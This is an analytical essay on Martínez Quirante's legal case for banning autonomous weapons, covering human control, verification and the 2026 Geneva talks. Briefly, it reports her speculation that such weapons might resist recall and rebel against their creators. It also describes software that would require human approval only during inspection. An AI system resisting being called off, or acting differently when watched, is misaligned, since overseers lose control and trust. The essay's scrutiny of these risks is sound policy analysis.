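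Martínez Quirante compares autonomous weapons with armies that escape civilian control. In nineteenth-century Spain, even in democratic periods, government and parliament could not interfere with the army's budget or its decisions to intervene. She considers dismantling this "military autonomy" the key issue in Spain's transition to democracy. She concludes that if a state cannot tolerate an autonomous army, it cannot tolerate autonomous weapons either.

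The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an army that defies the government has officers with ambitions of their own, which weapons lack. She gives a more plausible reason for concern elsewhere in the 2019 chapter, where she says these weapons let governments act with less public scrutiny. Soldiers can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. A government with perfect control over its weapons would not face that check, so such control could itself endanger democracy.

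### A tool or a delegate?

Her opponents can reply that a weapon is a tool and cannot be a delegate. Article 9 deals with transfers between public bodies, and a drone is not one. Nobody says that a state delegates its powers to a landmine, although a mine kills people no soldier has chosen.

She could answer that this is her point, since the state would be handing a decision to something that cannot lawfully hold it. That answer depends on how much the machine decides. A mine decides nothing, and a munition that dives on any radar of a given type decides very little. But a drone that must judge whether destroying a truckload of shells justifies killing a family in a cellar would be making a judgment that the law expects of a commander. Human Rights Watch likewise says that fully autonomous weapons are, for some legal purposes, closer to soldiers than to ordinary weapons. The argument from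 delegation is therefore strongest against weapons that make open-ended judgments and barely applies to those that follow narrow criteria.

Martínez Quirante describes the machine in more than one way. In her chapter for González López and colleagues, she takes up a suggestion by the jurist Boix Palop that algorithms used by public authorities are equivalent to regulations, so they should be public, unalterable and open to appeal. But people make regulations in advance, so if the algorithm is the state's own rule, the drone is applying a decision the state has already made. She can avoid this conclusion only for systems that rewrite their rules as they learn.

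The analogy with delegation is also hard to reconcile with the responsibility gap. Under Article 9, a delegate's decision counts as the decision of the body that delegated the power, so if the drone were a delegate, killing the farmer would be the state's own act.

At several points, Martínez Quirante writes that autonomous weapons might have a "survival instinct", refuse to give up their powers, and rebel against their creators. Yet in a 2021 chapter, she and Rodríguez Álvarez insist that artificial intelligence is only a simulation and warn against science-fiction scenarios. Her argument does not depend on rebellion, because a weapon can also become impossible to call off if its radio link breaks or its attack ends before anyone can react.

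Even then, the strength of the objection depends on how long the weapon operates on its own. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but lawyers do not consider firing one an unlawful delegation. The objection is much stronger against a drone that searches for targets on its own for two days.

She is also inconsistent about how absolute the rule is. In the chapter for González López and colleagues, she writes that no state may delegate the power to kill to an algorithm with discretion. In 2019, however, she would have allowed states to develop autonomous weapons for clearly defensive purposes under certain conditions, including revocability or clear human control. If no state may delegate this power, making the delegation revocable does not make it permissible.

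### What human control has to include

In his foreword to the 2019 book, Noel Sharkey warns that having a human "in the control loop" could mean no more than programming a weapon or pressing a button to activate it. Martínez Quirante says states should require much more, with human control when commanders set the strategy, when officers turn it into operations, and when units use the weapon. She also says people and the weapon must be able to communicate in both directions throughout.

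She borrows a classification of human roles from the military analyst Paul Scharre. Her own examples show where she sees the trouble.

| Human role | What the person does | Her example |
|---|---|---|
| Essential operator | Verifies the target and authorises the attack | MANTIS, a German air-defence system |
| Fail-safe | Sets which threats to attack, supervises, and can cancel | Phalanx, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship |
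| Moral agent | Decides only to activate the weapon | Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition |
| Spectator | Nothing; the weapon decides when, where and how to attack | A future system built on neural networks |

She thinks the spectator's weapon would threaten the survival of society. For the fail-safe and the moral agent, she sees a legal problem only where the machine has discretion. This is probably why she elsewhere counts Phalanx among the systems with meaningful human control, since deciding to shoot down an incoming missile takes little discretion and the crew can still cancel. She also says that the Harpy can identify people and judge whether they are combatants. This is probably a mistake, because her chapter with Rodríguez Álvarez lists it as an anti-radiation weapon, which homes in on radar.

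Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez propose controlling the weapon before the attack through legal and technical protocols that it cannot override, and during the attack through physical controls in the operator's hands. It is unclear whether they require both, because their Spanish sentence begins with "both" but then joins the two with "or". If either were enough, a munition that nobody could recall would meet the requirement as long as someone had programmed it properly. Martínez Quirante's demand for control at every level suggests that she means both.

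The power to cancel does little good if the operator believes whatever the screen shows. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because it seems more reliable than one's own judgment. The two authors worry about this bias, and would let algorithms support human decisions in war but not replace them. So the operator needs enough information and time to disagree with the machine, and must sometimes do so. In her June 2026 interview, reported by RTP, Martínez Quirante worried about weapons that end up deciding independently of people, and called for rules that would also bind the operators of these systems.

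### When a person makes the final decision

Some critics doubt that any rule can secure this kind of judgment. Ramos-Zaga (2025), in *Insuficiencia estructural del control humano significativo en armas autónomas*, argues that meaningful human control is structurally insufficient because the algorithms are opaque and hard to predict, and responsibility is spread too thinly. He adds that the phrase is vague, which first helped governments accept it and later let them interpret it to suit their own strategies. The headline of Morales's September 2026 article makes a related complaint, that the UN had diluted control over autonomous weapons.

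This criticism only slightly weakens Martínez Quirante's objection to the weapons, because she would say that nobody should use a weapon that nobody can control properly. It is a bigger problem for a treaty that requires human control, because a state could put a person in front of a screen and claim to comply.

Suppose targeting software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and an officer must approve each one. The software's records list one building as a barracks, but the soldiers moved out years ago and it is now a school. The officer approves the strike because the software has usually been right, and the strike kills the children inside.

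A person made the final decision, so the software was not acting as an autonomous weapon, and investigators have someone to question. That person can say he relied on the system his army gave him.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Several officers could share the work and spend longer on each target, but extra time would not help an officer who had only the old records to look at. He could stop the strike but didn't have the information to judge whether he should, so a treaty that only required a human to make the final decision would not have protected the children.

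## A preventive treaty or later regulation

Martínez Quirante asks states to apply the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, to autonomous weapons. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Nobody knows how often autonomous weapons would kill people unlawfully, and she does not want states to find out by using them. In her 2018 speech for ICRAC, she called for a preventive treaty. The IDEES article she wrote with colleagues also mentions a moratorium as an alternative to a total ban.

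Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar whom she cites repeatedly, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle gives no guidance when every option carries a risk. A ban on autonomous weapons also carries a risk, because more civilians would die if Arkin is right that robots would spare civilians whom soldiers would kill.

She therefore needs a reason to treat the two risks differently. The best one in her texts is that only one of them is permanent. States can repeal a ban if the machines turn out to be humane, but she told the 2018 meeting that once these weapons have produced new kinds of conflict, it will be "practically impossible to return to the starting position".

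In his foreword to the 2019 book, Noel Sharkey says that a government could spend its defence budget on autonomous weapons and then find that they comply with the laws of war less well than it had hoped. If a serious war breaks out, it may redefine compliance so that it can use them. Sharkey says this has already happened with aerial bombardment and submarine warfare.

Calling later regulation "practically impossible" is still an exaggeration. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them in 1997, and those states then destroyed millions of them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had put them into general use, and that ban has lasted better. It was also easier to accept, because armies had much less to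 gain from blinding lasers than they now expect from autonomy.

Her other reason for wanting a ban soon is the risk of an arms race. In the speech she warned that autonomous weapons would make states readier to use force, and that if some states built them, others would have a strong incentive to follow. She also feared that armies could easily disconnect the controls that require a person to check an attack twice. An arms race would give them a reason to do so, since waiting for a human decision would slow them down.

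The IDEES article offers weak evidence for this argument. It compares about 200 laboratory simulations of nuclear explosions in China between 2014 and 2018 with 50 in the United States, a comparison that has little to do with autonomous weapons. The argument does not depend on those figures, but it also helps her opponents, because a state that fears falling behind will hesitate to sign a ban that its rivals might secretly break.

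### Armed drones in private hands

Martínez Quirante expects autonomous weapons to spread beyond armies, first to terrorists and hackers and then to ordinary citizens. Her fear that pocket drones will become the new handgun depends on several predictions all coming true: that military technology will pass to the police and then to private owners, that Americans will claim a right to an armed drone, that courts will accept the claim, and that people in other countries, who have no such right, will then arm themselves to keep up. In her 2019 chapter she imagines 300 million armed drones in place of America's 300 million guns, and seven billion potential owners worldwide. She calls these drones individualised weapons of mass destruction.

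The first prediction is plausible, since police forces and hobbyists already fly drones. The legal prediction is much weaker. In *Heller*, one of the two rulings she relies on, the Supreme Court extended the Second Amendment to "bearable arms" that did not exist in the eighteenth century, which supports her prediction. But the judges also accepted that governments may ban "dangerous and unusual weapons", and a drone that selects its own human targets would be an obvious candidate. It is also unclear whether anyone "bears" a weapon that flies by itself.

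She also criticises the Federal Aviation Administration for missing the danger. Yet the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which she cites in a footnote on a different point, prohibits flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the agency's authorisation. Her figure of 30,000 American gun deaths a year is a poor guide to what armed drones would do, because more than half of those deaths are suicides. The scenario is speculative, although cheap armed drones are a reasonable concern.

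The treaty Martínez Quirante wants would not stop a private owner from buying a drone, because it would be a protocol to the CCW, which deals with armed conflict. National laws would have to do that, and she expects them to be easy to pass in Europe and difficult in the United States. A treaty could help indirectly if it kept anyone from developing the technology.

### What she would ban and what she would allow

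In their 2021 chapter, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez call for a binding instrument that would prohibit states from developing, researching or fielding weapons that lack meaningful human control.

The ban on research is the most ambitious part. Even the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop or produce biological weapons, does not mention research. Software that follows a person from the air can guide a rescue team or a bomb, and a laboratory may not know how its software will be used. The two authors wrote in 2019 that they did not want to paralyse artificial intelligence, but they did not explain how a regulator would separate forbidden research from the rest.

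Martínez Quirante's 2019 chapter makes an exception for clearly defensive weapons, but the exception requires more than revocable powers or clear human control. States would also need a preventive compliance system and would have to demonstrate that the algorithms had "the basic characteristics of humanity". Read strictly, that last condition would rule out every such weapon, because she and her colleagues argue in the IDEES article that no machine can have ethics or intuition. She probably did not intend this, since the book's epilogue recommends limiting research to defensive uses under human control.

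The bigger difficulty is that Martínez Quirante does not trust the word "defensive". Both the IDEES article and the 2021 chapter call national defence a subterfuge, and the article says states use it to be the first to field autonomous weapons. The authors want no "communicating vessels" between defence systems and systems built to kill people.

Distinguishing defensive from offensive weapons will not work, because a state can describe almost any weapon it owns as defensive. The 2021 chapter lists an armed tower that a Turkish company built to control the border with Syria. Its purpose is defensive, but it could kill people just as an offensive weapon could.

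A distinction based on what a weapon targets would be firmer. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles never has to choose between people, regardless of who started the war. The remark about communicating vessels is close to this distinction, because it contrasts defence systems with those meant for "lethal action against people". But a software update could add people to the list of targets, so other states would need some way to check for such changes.

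### Inspecting software

In the epilogue to their book, Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez propose:

- a clear legal definition of a completely autonomous lethal system;
- treaties that ban research and development, with agreements to verify that nobody is experimenting;
- Article 36 reviews of autonomous weapons that remain under human control;
- national laws that restrict private laboratories, backed by administrative and criminal penalties;
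- inspectors and compliance officers inside laboratories that work on artificial intelligence.

In her own chapter, Martínez Quirante also proposes legal protection for whistleblowers, and suggests in a footnote that the United Nations could find new jobs for scientists who report illegal work. She wants inspectors to be able to connect projects that a company has split between several research centres, perhaps to hide their combined purpose.

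Her model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects states' nuclear programmes. The comparison is weak. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to make and hide, whereas an autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely controlled one only in its code. According to ElHuffPost's *Ucrania prueba drones con IA que identifican y apuntan a personas* (2026), Ukraine is experimenting with drones that find soldiers, follow them and wait for a final order to attack. An inspector might confirm that such a drone waits for the order, but its owner could remove that step the next day.

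The epilogue cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as proof that controls do not prevent corruption. Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced emissions only then. A weapon's software could similarly require human approval during an inspection but not in battle.

Whistleblowers may therefore matter more than inspectors, because the engineer who wrote the update knows what it does. But they would be easiest to protect in countries with independent courts and a free press. An engineer in an authoritarian state would take a grave risk, and the offer of a job abroad would help only if he could leave.

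Opponents also ask how states can ban something they have not defined. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez call such complications a "perfect excuse" for delay. They are partly right, since lawyers often work with terms whose limits are unclear. The preliminary agreement on a definition that Morales reported in September 2026 has made the excuse harder to use, but it does not solve the problem of verification.

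### Google and Project Maven

Some governments preferred voluntary measures. In November 2017, the Spanish ambassador Julio Herraiz supported voluntary transparency and the exchange of good practice on legal reviews. Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez called such measures "totally insufficient".

In her chapter, she uses the nuclear industry to argue that an industry needs outside regulators as well as its own rules. American operators created their own safety institute after the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators worldwide formed an association after Chernobyl, but the Fukushima disaster still happened in 2011.

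She was more hopeful about Google. The company had a Pentagon contract for Project Maven, which used its recognition software on images from military drones and satellites. Thousands of people signed a letter demanding that Google cancel the contract, and many employees resigned. Academics including Peter Asaro of ICRAC joined the protest. In 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised a policy against developing military applications of artificial intelligence. Martínez Quirante called the episode an example of "a promising principle of regulation".

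After Google left Maven, the Pentagon turned to other contractors, including the software company Palantir, which now supplies the Maven targeting system to American forces. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop artificial intelligence for weapons.

These events bear out her judgment of voluntary measures but count against her optimism about Google. The employees changed what Google did for only a few years, and the Pentagon found another supplier, whereas a law could have bound both the company and the Pentagon.

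Her treaty might not have covered Maven either, because the system helps people choose targets and so is not an autonomous weapon. *AI: Seek and Destroy* (Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli, 2026) describes a similar problem with Lavender and Gospel, two targeting platforms whose human oversight is often a cursory approval that takes a few seconds. A ban would cover such systems only if the treaty defined human control as informed judgment and somebody enforced the definition.

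### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many governments favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross set out its version in 2021. That version would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and also those designed or used to attack people. It would limit what the other weapons may target and where and how long they may operate, and would keep them away from civilians. A person would have to supervise each weapon and be able to switch it off. In their joint appeal of August 2026, the committee's president and the UN Secretary-General asked states to begin negotiations before the end of the year, Radiocable reports.

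The Red Cross's position is closer to Martínez Quirante's than her talk of a total ban suggests. Both would prohibit machines from choosing which people to kill, and both could accept a supervised gun that shoots down missiles.

The Red Cross's position and the 2021 chapter differ on weapons that attack objects. For example, a munition might circle over a stretch of sea for an hour and dive on any enemy warship whose radar it detects. The Red Cross might allow this if there were no civilians in the area and an operator could call the munition off. Under the 2021 chapter, it would be illegal unless a person controlled the choice of target and the attack. The Red Cross also concentrates on how states design and use weapons, and does not propose to prohibit research.

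Martínez Quirante's own legal theory supports the Red Cross's position on this point. She objects to giving machines discretion, and a munition that reacts to one type of radar has almost none. Her best reply is the practical argument that states allowed to build machines that hunt for ships will have most of what they need to build machines that hunt for people, and inspectors will have the same difficulty telling the two apart.

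### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's expert group had worked since 2023 on the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The review conference in Geneva in November 2026 had to decide what to do next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. More than 100 states supported a new law, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report.

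Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. After an all-night session that ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, the conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for this work. The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

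Most accounts blame Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists quoted by ABC News also accuse the United States. It is hard to know how much each country contributed, because under a consensus rule, once one state has objected, others that dislike the text can keep quiet.

Since 2012, US policy has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Noel Sharkey complained in his foreword that the Pentagon had never defined the phrase. ABC News describes the United States as one of the leading developers that want fewer restrictions. Spain has moved beyond the voluntary measures of 2017. In 2022 it joined six other European states in a paper that proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating other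 autonomous weapons. This two-tier approach falls short of what Martínez Quirante asks of her own government.

Support for a new law has clearly grown since 2018, when Sharkey counted 26 states in favour of a ban. But the current count isn't directly comparable with Sharkey's, because many of the states that now want a binding law would accept one that mostly regulates. The 26 weren't fully united either, since they included China, which wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development.

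The majority could negotiate outside the CCW, as the states that banned anti-personnel mines did. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations on autonomous weapons. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez would accept a separate treaty, but it would probably begin without the countries most able to build the weapons. It could still discourage companies in the member states from supplying parts and software.

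### Whether a ban can still be preventive

Some of these weapons are already in use. Gutiérrez (2026), in *El intento de la ONU de regular los "robots asesinos"*, links the renewed calls for a treaty to the growing deployment of autonomous weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. However, activists cited by ABC News say that armies have used drones that can strike independently only in a few cases and not yet on a large scale.

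The reports differ partly because people use "autonomous" loosely. Drones that steer themselves to a target chosen by an operator are not autonomous weapons, nor is software that recommends a building to bomb. Counting them makes the ban look far too late. But even on the cautious account, states can no longer prevent the first use of autonomous weapons, and the starting position that Martínez Quirante described in 2018 no longer exists. In the June 2026 interview published by RTP, she still described weapons that decide independently of people as a future possibility.

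States can still prevent autonomous weapons from becoming normal, but they may have little time. Ukraine is testing drones that already find and follow a soldier and need a person only for the final order. Jamming will tempt both sides to do without that order, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive one. A ban agreed in 2028 would be preventive if most armies still left the final order to a person then, but the agreement reached in Geneva does not require them to.
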